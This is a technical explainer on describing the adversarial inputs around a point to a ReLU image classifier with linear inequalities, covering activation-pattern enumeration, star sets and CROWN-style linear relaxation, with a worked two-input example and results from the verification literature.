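# Describing the adversarial inputs around a point with linear inequalities

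## The set to be described and the form of the description

An image classifier takes in a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Nearly all image classifiers today are neural networks, and a very slight change to a picture, often too small for a person to see, can make them return a wrong label. The changed picture is called an adversarial example. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, researchers had shown by 2004 that the linear classifiers in spam filters could be fooled in the same way. In 2013 two groups independently found how to produce adversarial examples for neural networks by gradient optimisation, which changes the input in the direction that most favours the wrong label. Defences remain imperfect, and stronger attacks have broken many published ones.

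In this literature, an attack is a program that searches for adversarial examples and returns them one at a time. But an adversarial example is almost never isolated, because a network's scores vary continuously with its input. If the wrong label has the strictly highest score at one point, it also has the highest score at every point close enough. The task is to describe the set of adversarial inputs around the original input, or a large part of it, with a list of linear inequalities, so that every input satisfying them provably gets the wrong label.

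A single adversarial example does not show how far the failure extends. This limitation of attacks led Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, to look for whole regions guaranteed to contain only adversarial examples. The volume of such a region also gives a guaranteed minimum for the share of nearby inputs that are adversarial.

### The classifier and the ball

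A classifier with n inputs and K classes is a function f that turns a list of n numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), into K scores. The class with the highest score is the label. For a greyscale picture, the n numbers are pixel intensities between 0 and 1, as in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016). Many networks then convert the scores into probabilities, but this keeps their order, so we can ignore the conversion here.

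Between input and scores lie layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds them up together with a constant, and passes the result h through an activation function. The most common one is the ReLU (rectified linear unit):

ReLU(h) = max(h, 0)

A ReLU leaves a positive h unchanged and sets a negative h to zero. Everything else in such a network is linear, so all the difficulty in describing its mistakes comes from the ReLU's change of slope at zero.

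"Close to the original" needs a definition too. The L-infinity distance between two inputs is the largest change to any single coordinate. Carlini and Wagner picture it as a budget: every pixel may change by up to the limit, and there is no cap on how many pixels change. The L-infinity ball of radius ε around an original input x⁰ is then the set of all x with

xᵢ ≤ x⁰ᵢ + ε and xᵢ ≥ x⁰ᵢ − ε, for i = 1, …, n.

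The "ball" is a box described by 2n linear inequalities, two per coordinate. A 28-by-28 picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so it needs 1,568 inequalities. Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, which tightens some of the bounds but still leaves a box. *Training Provably Robust Models by Polyhedral Envelope Regularization* (Liu, Salzmann and Süsstrunk, 2019) builds this restriction into its method.

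Calling an input in the ball "misclassified" assumes that the correct label is still the same, for example, that a picture of a 7 is still a picture of a 7 after every pixel has changed by ε. This is reasonable for small ε, but no inequality proves it, and Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the usual distances matches human perception perfectly.

### The adversarial set

Now fix a wrong class t, the target. The margin of t over another class y is the difference of their scores, f_t(x) − f_y(x). The network assigns x to t when t beats every competitor, so the adversarial set for target t is

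A_t = { x in the ball : f_t(x) − f_y(x) > 0 for every class y ≠ t }.

With K classes there are K − 1 margins, and all of them must be positive. Such a set, made up of the inputs that a function maps into a given set of outputs, is called a preimage, and much of the relevant work uses that term. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a small network that assigns each position on a square to one of four parking lots. The positions assigned to lot 1 are those where the three score differences y₁ − y₂, y₁ − y₃ and y₁ − y₄ are all at least zero.

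Often any wrong class will do, and the set to be described is then the union of the sets A_t over the K − 1 wrong classes, leaving aside exact ties. An input belongs to this union if class 1 wins, or class 2 wins, and so on. A list of inequalities that must all hold cannot express that "or", so the standard practice is to handle each target separately and put the results side by side. Carlini and Wagner treat an untargeted attack, one that accepts any wrong label, as a shortcut for running a targeted attack against each wrong class in turn. There are nine targets for ten digits and 999 for the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet picture collection, of which Carlini and Wagner sampled 100 at random to save time.

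The same structure appears in the files read by verifiers, programs that try to prove that every input in a region gets a given class. In the annual contest reported in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), each file defines what counts as a counterexample. For robustness in a box, the definition is a series of conditions joined by "or", and it is met if any other class wins. A tool that shows that no input in the box meets this definition has proved the network robust there. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives the current version of the file format, which combines bounds on the inputs and comparisons between the outputs using "and" and "or".

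The adversarial set is easy to write down if the conditions can include the scores. The goal is to describe it in terms of the inputs alone. The margins are linear in the scores, but the scores are not linear in the inputs.

### A network with two inputs

A network small enough to check by hand shows the problem. It has two inputs, two ReLU units and two classes, the original class o and the target t. The score of o is always 1. The score of t is ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). There is only one margin:

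m(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 1

The original input is (0, 0) and the radius is 1, so the ball is the square [−1, 1]², with area 4. At this input, m(0, 0) = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and the network correctly outputs o. At (1, 0), both units are on and m = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so (1, 0) is a concrete adversarial example.

Points where m is exactly zero are ties. Here they count as adversarial, so the adversarial set is the part of the square where m ≥ 0. This convention is convenient because polyhedra include their own edges, and it doesn't change the set's area in this example because the ties form a broken line with no area. Ladner and colleagues note that, in software, the details of floating-point arithmetic can change whether a point very near the boundary counts as a counterexample. Under their 2026 rules, a counterexample whose outputs meet the conditions only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ earns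 full points but cannot overturn another tool's proof.

In the square, x₁ runs to the right and x₂ upwards. The left half is harmless, and the right half is adversarial except for a notch cut into it from the middle. The boundary between the harmless and adversarial points runs in straight lines from (0, 1) to (½, ½), then to (½, −½), then to (0, −1). The notch is a trapezoid with parallel sides of length 2 and 1 and a depth of ½, so its area is 0.75. The right half has area 2, so the adversarial set has area 1.25, or about 31% of the ball.

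This picture is drawn in the space of inputs, whereas the "adversarial polytope" of Wong and Kolter (2017), despite its name, is a set of outputs. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* uses the term for the set of all final scores that the network can produce from inputs in the ball, whether harmless or adversarial. For networks of several layers this set is non-convex, as Wong and Kolter point out, so it is not strictly a polytope. In the two-input network, the score of t ranges from 0 to 2 while the score of o stays at 1, so their set is a straight segment. t wins or ties on half of that segment but on only 31% of the inputs. We can therefore use the reachable scores to determine whether a mistake is possible, but we learn very little from them about where in the ball the mistakes are or how much of it they fill.

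### Half-spaces and polyhedra

The building block for a description in the inputs is the half-space constraint, a single linear inequality

a·x + b ≥ 0

where a is a list of n fixed numbers, b is one more number, and a·x means a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ. The points where the left side equals zero form a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. The constraint keeps everything on one side of it. A polyhedron is the set of points that satisfy a finite list of half-space constraints at once, and a bounded polyhedron is called a polytope. The ball is a polytope, and so is any polyhedron once one adds the ball's own inequalities to the list.

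Stacking the constraints gives a compact notation. Move each constant to the right and flip the signs, and the list becomes

Wx ≤ c

where the matrix W has one row per constraint and the comparison applies entry by entry. For example, the right-hand strip of the square, where x₁ is at least ½, has the four constraints x₁ ≤ 1, −x₁ ≤ −½, x₂ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ 1. The rows of W are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and c = (1, −½, 1, 1). To test whether the point (0.7, −0.2) belongs, multiply to get Wx = (0.7, −0.7, −0.2, 0.2) and compare with c. Every entry passes, so the point is in.

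Checking membership therefore takes one matrix-vector product, whatever the size of the network the description came from. Running the network on a point also decides whether that point is adversarial, so the main advantage of the description is that one can compute with the region as a whole. For example, finding the point of a polyhedron nearest to the original in L-infinity distance is a linear program, and Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, describe the algorithms for such problems as reliable and efficient. For the strip, that distance is ½. Finding the nearest adversarial point directly from the network means searching through a nonlinear function.

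Polyhedra are limited to convex shapes, however many inequalities define them. A set is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. Each inequality defines a half-space, which is convex because if a·x + b and a·x′ + b are both at least zero, then so is any weighted average of the two, which is the value at a point between x and x′. The polyhedron is the intersection of these half-spaces, and an intersection of convex sets is convex.

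The adversarial set of the little network is not convex. The points (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1) both have margin 0.1 and are adversarial, but their midpoint, (0.1, 0), has margin −0.8 and is not. No single polyhedron can equal this set, because a polyhedron that contains both points also contains their midpoint.

In a purely linear classifier, with no ReLU units, every margin has the form a·x + b, so the K − 1 margins and the 2n bounds of the ball describe the set exactly. ReLU units put bends in the margin, and in the example these rule out such a description only for the adversarial part. The margin in this example is a sum of ReLUs of linear functions minus a constant, so it is convex, and the points where a convex function stays below a threshold form a convex set. The harmless part is therefore a convex hexagon, while the adversarial part has the dent. In a larger network, where later layers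 subtract some units from others, neither part need be convex.

### Exact, inner and outer descriptions

One solution is to use several polyhedra. A ReLU network is linear within any region where no unit switches on or off, so one can divide the ball into these regions and describe the adversarial set exactly as a union of polyhedra. One can use an exact description to answer any question about the set, such as whether it contains a given point, what its volume is, or where its boundary lies. But Zhang and colleagues call the exact computation intractable at scale because the number of possible on-off combinations grows exponentially with the number of units. A better algorithm seems unlikely to solve this in general. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) cites a proof that computing an exact preimage is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting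 all the solutions of a logical puzzle. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that even deciding whether the set is empty is NP-complete for ReLU networks.

The alternative is to accept an error and control its direction. An inner description, or under-approximation, is a region in which every point is adversarial, though it may miss some adversarial points. An outer description, or over-approximation, contains every adversarial point in the ball and may also contain harmless ones. In *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) describe the inner region as one where membership implies the output property, and the outer region as one where the output property implies membership.

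The strip x₁ ≥ ½ is an inner description of the example. ReLU(h) is never less than h, so the margin is at least (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) − 1 = 2x₁ − 1, which is nonnegative throughout the strip. The strip has area 1, so its coverage, the share of the adversarial set's volume that it contains, is 1/1.25 = 80%. It misses points such as (0.2, 0.9), where the margin is 0.1. The right half of the square, x₁ ≥ 0, is an outer description. It contains the whole adversarial set and the harmless notch, which has area 0.75. No smaller polyhedron contains the adversarial set, because the set includes the four corners of the right half, and any convex region that includes those corners includes the whole half.

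The choice between the inner and outer regions depends on what one wants to guarantee. The inner region is needed to find inputs that certainly fail, or to prove that *at least* a certain share of the ball is adversarial. In the example, the strip proves a share of at least 25%. Zhang and colleagues rule out outer descriptions for such lower bounds because the harmless points they include would inflate the figure. The outer region shows where the network is safe from the target, since every point in the ball outside it is harmless. It also limits the adversarial share to *at most* 50% in the example. If the outer region is empty, the network assigns no input in the ball to the target class.

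Björklund and colleagues say that under-approximations offer the stronger guarantee because every input in them has the property in question. This is true when the property is what one wants to certify, but when the property is misclassification, an outer region may well be more useful to someone defending the network. Liu and colleagues take the defender's side. They use linear inequalities to bound a region around the original input that is guaranteed to contain no adversarial example, so the rest of the ball is an outer description of all the misclassified inputs together.

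Listing inputs that are certain to be adversarial requires the inner description, which need not be a single polyhedron. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) states the task as finding, for a desired coverage c, non-overlapping polytopes that lie inside the true set and together contain at least the fraction c of its volume. Because the polytopes do not overlap, their volumes add up. In the two-input example, the strip alone is enough for any c up to 0.8. A larger c requires a second polytope, because any convex region inside the adversarial set must be separated from the harmless hexagon by a straight line, and of all such lines the vertical one at x₁ = ½ leaves the most area on the far side.

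## Exact descriptions from activation patterns

A unit in a ReLU network is on when the sum h it computes is positive, and off otherwise. Running the network once on an input gives its activation pattern, the record of which units are on. The network is affine on the set of inputs that share a pattern, so the adversarial inputs in that set form a polytope.

### One pattern, one polytope

Suppose the first layer has a weight matrix M₁ and a list of constants v₁, so that its units compute h₁ = M₁x + v₁. Fix a pattern, and let D₁ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each first-layer unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The layer's output is then D₁(M₁x + v₁), and the second layer computes

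h₂ = M₂D₁(M₁x + v₁) + v₂ = (M₂D₁M₁)x + (M₂D₁v₁ + v₂).

The two brackets on the right contain only fixed numbers, so every h in the second layer has the form a·x + b, as in the first. Repeating the substitution gives the same form for any further layers and for the scores. For inputs with this pattern, the whole network is therefore one affine function (a linear function plus a constant), f(x) = Cx + d.

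Each unit contributes one half-space, a·x + b ≥ 0 if the unit is on in the pattern and −a·x − b ≥ 0 if it is off. The a and b of a second-layer unit depend on which first-layer units are on, so we calculate them by assuming that the first layer matches the pattern. This isn't circular, because the first layer's half-spaces exclude every input for which the assumption is false.

Each competing class y contributes one more half-space, because its margin is now linear in the inputs:

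(C_t − C_y)·x + d_t − d_y ≥ 0,

where C_t is the row of C that belongs to class t. With the 2n bounds of the ball, a network of N units needs N + (K − 1) + 2n inequalities per pattern. Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, tested a digit classifier with 784 inputs, 40 units and two classes. One pattern of that network takes 40 + 1 + 1,568 = 1,609 inequalities.

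Every adversarial input has some pattern and lies in that pattern's polytope, and every point of each polytope is adversarial. The union of the polytopes over all patterns is therefore exactly the adversarial set. A point where some h is zero can belong to two polytopes, but the affine functions of both patterns agree there. The shared faces have no volume, so the volumes of the polytopes add up to the volume of the set.

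### The running example in three pieces

The two-input network has one unit that computes x₁ + x₂ and another that computes x₁ − x₂, so there are four activation patterns to consider.

- Both units are on where x₁ ≥ |x₂|. The margin there is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) − 1 = 2x₁ − 1, so the adversarial part is {x₁ ≥ |x₂|, x₁ ≥ ½}. Within the square this is a trapezoid of area 0.75.
- Only the first unit is on where x₂ ≥ |x₁|. The margin is x₁ + x₂ − 1, and the adversarial part is {x₂ ≥ |x₁|, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1}, a triangle with corners (½, ½), (0, 1) and (1, 1) and area 0.25.
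- Only the second unit is on in the mirror image of that region, where x₂ ≤ −|x₁|. The adversarial part is {x₂ ≤ −|x₁|, x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1}, again with area 0.25.
- Both units are off where x₁ ≤ −|x₂|. The margin is −1 throughout, so this pattern contributes nothing.

The areas sum to 1.25, which matches the direct calculation for the whole set. The notch that no single polyhedron could reproduce is now the gap between the three pieces.

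### From one attack to its neighbours

With more than a few units, checking every activation pattern is impractical, and most patterns match no input. A successful attack gives a better starting point. At the adversarial example (1, 0), both units are on, which gives seven inequalities: two from the units, one from the margin and four from the square.

Some of these inequalities are redundant. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2020) tests each inequality by removing it and using a linear program to find how far a point can move in its direction while satisfying the others. If no point can pass the removed inequality's limit, that inequality is redundant. A quick check against a bounding box finds about 90% of the redundant inequalities beforehand. In the example, four inequalities remain, one for each side of the trapezoid.

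The search continues across the two surviving sides where a unit switches, x₁ = x₂ and x₁ = −x₂. It does not cross x₁ = 1, which is the edge of the ball, or x₁ = ½, beyond which the inputs are harmless. Crossing x₁ = x₂ turns the second unit off, and the new pattern gives the upper triangle. Crossing x₁ = −x₂ gives the lower one. From the upper triangle, the only other switch is at x₁ + x₂ = 0. The margin on that line is −1, so no point on it is adversarial and the search need not cross it. The same is true for the lower triangle, so the search ends with all three pieces.

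Flipping one unit per crossing is usually right. Jordan and colleagues prove that the regions fit together face to face, and that neighbours differ in exactly one unit if the weights are in general position, meaning they have no special coincidences. Real networks do have such coincidences. Two units may switch along the same hyperplane. A unit may also have h equal to zero throughout one region, because everything that feeds it is off, but not throughout the next. Vincent and Schwager handle both cases by going through the layers in order. They recompute the half-space of each unit that switches at the crossing or had h constantly zero, set the unit to off if the new h is constantly zero, and flip it otherwise. All other units keep their state.

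A search that crosses between regions only at adversarial points finds the part of the adversarial set connected to the attack, but may miss other parts in the ball. To describe the whole set, the search must also pass through the harmless regions. Vincent and Schwager's algorithm does this, keeping a list of patterns still to visit and stopping when the list is empty.

### Carrying sets through the layers

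Before this region-by-region search, exact methods worked forward through the network, layer by layer. Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, start from a union of polyhedra in the input space. Each affine step maps a polyhedron to another polyhedron. At a layer of k ReLU units, their method cuts each polyhedron into up to 2ᵏ pieces according to the signs of the k sums, then sets the negative coordinates in each piece to zero. This gives the exact set of reachable scores as a union of polyhedra. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) list the method as ExactReach in the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*.

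To locate the mistakes in the input space, each output piece also needs a link to the inputs that produce it, and star sets provide one. A star set consists of all points

c + α₁v₁ + … + α_k v_k with Gα ≤ g,

where the centre c and the directions v₁, …, v_k are fixed and the variables α satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, use the form for pictures, with an image as the centre and further images as directions. An affine layer changes the centre and the directions but leaves the inequalities on α alone. A ReLU that can be on or off splits the star in two, and each half gains an inequality on α.

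Here the α are the input coordinates. In the running example, the first star has centre (0, 0), directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and inequalities that keep α₁ and α₂ between −1 and 1. The first layer turns the directions into (1, 1) and (1, −1). The piece with the first unit on and the second off adds the inequalities α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0 and α₁ − α₂ ≤ 0. On this piece, the ReLU step sets the second coordinate to zero, and the score of t becomes α₁ + α₂. Requiring that score to be at least 1 gives the inequalities of the upper triangle, which describe inputs directly because the α are still the input coordinates. Tran and colleagues point out that their exact scheme can construct a set of adversarial examples when a network fails the robustness test.

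The idea also applies to max-pooling units, which are common in image networks and output the largest value in a small block of pixels. Tran and colleagues create a separate star for each pixel that could have the largest value. In their example, a block contains the values 4 + α and 3, so the first is the maximum when α ≥ −1 and the second when α ≤ −1.

Vincent and Schwager get the link more directly, because their search never leaves the input space. For each region they know C and d, so a condition Ay ≤ b on the scores y = Cx + d becomes

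ACx ≤ b − Ad,

which is again a list of linear inequalities on x. If the condition is "t beats every other class", these are the margin half-spaces derived above. This backward step needs only multiplication. The forward step, from input pieces to output pieces, needs either the inverse of C, which does not exist for a network with 784 inputs and ten scores, or a costly projection.

A search in the input space can also return useful pieces before it finishes. Vincent and Schwager tested this on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with five inputs and 300 units. The networks should never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. For two networks that violated this rule, the algorithm found a polytope of violating inputs in 0.01 seconds. The fastest layer-by-layer method took more than five seconds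 because it had to complete its whole computation first. For two networks that satisfied the rule, the algorithm had to go through all the regions, which took 20 and 32 seconds, roughly twice as long as the layer-by-layer method.

### Regions grown from a single input

*Interpreting Neural Network Judgments via Minimal, Stable, and Symbolic Corrections* (Zhang, Solar-Lezama and Singh, 2018) is among the earliest work to build such polytopes around a chosen input. Its aim was to tell a rejected mortgage applicant which changes would have led to acceptance, not to study attacks, but the mathematical problem is the same, with "accepted" as the target class. The answer should be a region, because an applicant who lowers the debt ratio a little more than advised still expects to get the loan.

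The tool Polaris begins with an ordinary gradient attack that changes a few chosen features until the label flips. It reads the activation pattern at that point and writes the inequalities for the units, the class and the features that must stay fixed. Then it flips one unit at a time and uses a linear program to check whether the face shared by the current region and its neighbor contains an accepted input. It collects regions this way up to a set limit, which was 100 in the main experiments. Finally, it fits a triangle or a box inside the union of these regions and enlarges it by small random moves for as long as the volume grows.

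The networks had between 800 and 4,096 ReLU units, which is a lot for an exact method, but only two features could vary in the mortgage and theorem-proving tests, and at most 20 in the drawing test. Polaris returned a region for 85 of 100 mortgage applications, 81 of 100 theorems and 75 of 100 drawings. It took an average of 20 minutes per mortgage application, 2 minutes per theorem and 13 minutes per drawing.

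For four of the mortgage applications, Zhang, Solar-Lezama and Singh raised the limit to 2,000 regions and let only the debt ratio and the interest rate vary. The search found 88, 205, 214 and 1,325 connected regions before none were left. With all 1,325 regions, the fitted triangle was almost nine times as large as with 100. An exact description of the accepted inputs around one starting point can therefore contain more than a thousand polytopes, even when only two features vary.

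Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, also start from one input's pattern, but they try to enlarge its region by dropping inequalities. They drop them one layer at a time, starting with the last, and use a verifier to check each time that every input satisfying the remaining inequalities still gets the same label. If the check fails, they restore that layer's inequalities and try to drop them one unit at a time. The remaining inequalities define a convex region that may span many patterns. The number of verifier calls is at most the number of layers plus the number of units in the widest layer.

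In their own two-input example, the first layer computes x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂, and a second layer of two units follows. If x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the states of the second layer and the label are fixed, so these two inequalities describe the region completely. This does not work in the running example here. The points (1, 0) and (0.3, 0) have the same activation pattern, but only the first is adversarial, so the description still needs the margin inequality.

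Gopinath and colleagues also applied this to mistakes. They took a picture of a 1 that a small digit classifier had labeled a 2, extracted the region from its activation pattern, and used linear programming to fit a box inside it. Every picture in the box gets the same wrong label. They warn, however, that a region based on a full pattern may contain only the original input and a few others very close to it. In their ACAS Xu experiment, the 3,600 pattern-based regions they verified together covered only 5,532 inputs from their data, about one and a half each.

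### How many patterns there are

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, recalls the standard argument that once we guess the activation pattern and the violated condition, a linear program can check whether any input fits both. The problem is hard only because there are so many patterns.

N units allow 2ᴺ combinations of on and off, although no input produces most of them. Vincent and Schwager (2022), in a longer paper with the same title, cite evidence that Nⁿ is a better estimate of the number of regions for a network with n inputs. They show a random network with two inputs and 20 units that has 166 regions, while 2²⁰ is more than a million and 20² is 400. For images with 784 inputs, Nⁿ is far larger than 2ᴺ, so the only useful upper bound is 2ᴺ, which is about a trillion for 40 units.

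The number of activation patterns can be much lower within a small ball, because many units are on for every input in the ball or off for every input. Only the undecided units, which are on for some inputs in the ball and off for others, create new patterns, so u undecided units give at most 2ᵘ patterns. A search can also discard many combinations of on and off units at once. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (Strong, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes how the verifier Reluplex arranges the combinations as a tree and fixes one more unit at each branching. If a linear program shows that no input fits the units fixed so far, the search can discard the whole branch. An exact description still has to follow every branch that contains an adversarial input, whereas a verifier may stop at the first one it finds.

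The #P-hardness of exact preimages limits what such pruning can achieve. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) proves that counting the inputs for which a network violates a given property is #P-complete. The class #P ("sharp P") consists of problems of counting solutions, where any proposed solution is quick to check. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in #P, and #P-complete if it is also in #P. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, since the count also settles that question. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* traces the hardness of exact preimages to this work.

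A network that Wurm builds for other proofs illustrates the connection. It encodes a logical formula with n true-or-false variables and q clauses, each of which holds if at least one of three simple conditions holds. The network has n inputs, with about four units per variable and two per clause. Each corner of the cube [0, 1]ⁿ represents an assignment of the variables, with 0 as false and 1 as true, and the network's output there is the number of clauses that the assignment satisfies. At the centre of the cube, the output is 0.

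Let this output be the score of t, and give the original class the constant score q − ½. The cube is an L-infinity ball of radius ½ around its centre, which is not adversarial. A corner is adversarial exactly when its assignment satisfies all q clauses. Counting the adversarial corners therefore means counting the solutions of the formula, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.

### When exactness is worth its price

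Published tests give some idea of how exact methods perform on trained networks, which are not built to encode logical puzzles. Vincent and Schwager chained 50 copies of a small pendulum model into a network with 600 units and two inputs. They enumerated all 2,781 regions and computed their images in 87 seconds on a 2013 laptop. In their 2022 paper, they handle an aircraft taxiing system with about 100,000 regions and report that a few hundred units can produce 100,000 to a million regions within a given input set. Nobody has shown how to predict the number of regions accurately without enumerating them.

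With images, even the much smaller task of finding only the nearest adversarial point soon becomes slow. Jordan and colleagues visit regions in order of distance until they reach that point. For L-infinity distance, this took an average of 4.9 seconds per image on the 40-unit digit classifier and 1.5 seconds on one with 70 units. Five minutes was not enough on a classifier with three layers of 20 units, so the number of units is evidently a poor predictor of running time.

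These tests date from 2018 to 2022 and ran on modest hardware, so faster machines and parallel searches should have raised the limit by 2026. But ten more undecided neurons can multiply the number of patterns by about a thousand, and recent work on larger problems has moved away from exact descriptions. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, for example, accepts regions that may contain a small share of harmless inputs.

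An exact description is worth computing when few inputs can vary, as in control systems with two to five sensor readings, or when the ball is so small that few neurons are undecided. It also helps when someone needs to know what lies outside the adversarial set as well as inside it. In *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation and its Application*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) compute exact decision regions on two-dimensional slices of an ACAS Xu network in seconds. Their map shows a band of positions, behind and to the left of the aircraft, where the network advises a weak left turn towards the intruder. Sampling individual failures would not be enough to establish the edges of such a band, though it could suggest that the band exists.

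For an image classifier, it is usually feasible to compute only one or a few polytopes of the exact description, and these can be needlessly small. In the running example, the activation pattern of the attack (1, 0) gives the trapezoid, which covers 60% of the adversarial set. The strip x₁ ≥ ½ covers 80% because it also includes half of each triangle. The proof for the strip did not require determining whether either unit was on.

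## One guaranteed polyhedron from linear bounds on the network

The proof for the strip x₁ ≥ ½ used only the fact that ReLU(h) is never less than h. Linear relaxation extends this idea to whole networks. It bounds each undecided ReLU between two straight lines and carries these bounds back through the layers to get linear bounds on every margin in terms of the inputs. These give an inner and an outer description, each a single polyhedron, without enumerating activation patterns.

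### Two lines around each ReLU

Suppose we know numbers l and u such that a unit's sum h stays between l and u for every input in the region. If u ≤ 0, the unit is off throughout, and if l ≥ 0, it is on throughout. Only an undecided unit, with l < 0 < u, needs an approximation:

αh ≤ ReLU(h) ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l), with α anywhere between 0 and 1.

The lower line passes through the origin. It is valid because αh ≤ h when h is positive and αh ≤ 0 when h is negative. The upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u) on the graph of the ReLU. The ReLU is convex, so its graph lies below this line between l and u, but not outside that interval.

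In the first layer, h has the form a·x + b, and a box makes l and u easy to find. Each coordinate can move independently, so the minimum takes the lower end of every coordinate with a positive coefficient and the upper end of every coordinate with a negative one. For the ball of radius ε around x⁰, this gives

l = a·x⁰ + b − ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|),

and u is the same with a plus sign before ε. In the running example, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both range from −2 to 2 over the square, so both units are undecided and have the upper line h/2 + 1.

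The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at h = 0, where the gap is −ul/(u − l). A unit with a wider range can have a smaller maximum gap. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) compares a unit with range [−2, 18] and one with range [−4, 4]. The largest gap is 1.8 for the wide unit and 2 for the narrow one, because the wide unit is on for most of its range and the line stays close to the ReLU there.

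The lower slope α can be chosen freely. DeepPoly (Singh et al., 2019) uses either 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines, as Dimitrov and colleagues explain. CROWN, from *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng et al., 2018), allows any slope from 0 to 1 but follows the same area rule for ReLUs, setting α = 1 if u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise. CROWN also handles smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, with tangents and chords as the two lines.

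One could keep both lower lines, 0 and h. Together with the upper line, they form a triangle, the tightest convex region around the ReLU's graph on that range. But finding a bound would then mean solving a linear program, whereas substitution is enough with one line on each side.

### From the scores back to the inputs

A score is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. To bound it from below, we replace each output with its lower line if its weight is positive and with its upper line if its weight is negative. The result is linear in that layer's sums h. Each h is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so we can repeat the step, using the signs of the new weights to choose the lines. When we reach the inputs, we have a lower bound of the form a·x + b. For an upper bound, we swap the lower and upper lines.

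The running example has only one hidden layer, so imagine a second one with a unit that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Its lower bound needs the lower line for the first term and the upper line for the second:

α(x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂)/2 − 1.

With α = 0, the minimum of this expression over the square is −2, which is also the true minimum. With α = 1, it is −3. A looser l raises the upper line of this new unit, so the error carries over into every later layer. The ranges must be computed in order because the bounds for each layer require the lines of all earlier layers. For m layers of n units each, Zhang and colleagues report that CROWN takes on the order of m²n³ operations, which is polynomial, unlike the number of activation patterns.

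One more linear layer computes the margins by subtracting each competing score from the target's score. Subtracting before bounding is better than bounding the two scores separately. Suppose the target's score is 2r and the competitor's is r, where r = ReLU(h) and h ranges from −2 to 2. The margin is r, and with α = 1 its lower bound is h. Bounding the scores separately allows r to be low in one score and high in the other for the same input, so the lower bound becomes 2h − (h/2 + 1), which is −1 at h = 0 although the true margin there is 0.

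The CROWN paper used these bounds to certify the absence of adversarial examples. For a digit classifier with four layers of 1,024 units, it proved inputs safe from a randomly chosen target class within an average L-infinity radius of 0.00997. Fast-Lin, an earlier method that gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one, proved 0.00823. For a seven-layer classifier of small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), the radii were 0.00169 for CROWN and 0.00134 for Fast-Lin. Even the larger is less than half of one grey level out of 255. The radii may be this small partly because the network is fragile, but we cannot tell from these averages alone how much is due to fragility and how much to error in the bounds that has built up over the layers.

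### The inner polyhedron and the outer polyhedron

Write m(x) for the list of K − 1 margins of the target class. Back-substitution gives two matrices and two lists of constants such that

Ax + b ≤ m(x) ≤ A′x + b′ for every x in the region R.

The two descriptions follow in one line each:

- If x is in R and Ax + b ≥ 0, then m(x) ≥ Ax + b ≥ 0, so x is adversarial.
- If x is in R and m(x) ≥ 0, then A′x + b′ ≥ m(x) ≥ 0, so x satisfies the outer inequalities.

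The points of R with Ax + b ≥ 0 therefore form an inner description, and those with A′x + b′ ≥ 0 form an outer one. Using > instead of ≥ excludes ties from the inner description. If R is the whole ball, each description has K − 1 inequalities plus the 2n bounds of the ball. For ten digits and 784 pixels, that is 9 + 1,568 = 1,577 inequalities, regardless of the number of units in the network.

Zhang and colleagues give the numbers for their parking network over the square [0, 2]². The true set for lot 1 is the unit square [0, 1]². Two of the three inner inequalities are

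−4.12x₁ + x₂ + 2.98 ≥ 0 and 0.33x₁ − x₂ + 0.63 ≥ 0.

These two alone cut off the lower right and upper left corners and leave about 64% of the unit square. The outer inequalities are

−12.23x₁ − x₂ + 15.18 ≥ 0, −0.01x₁ − x₂ + 1.18 ≥ 0 and −1.06x₁ − x₂ + 2.24 ≥ 0.

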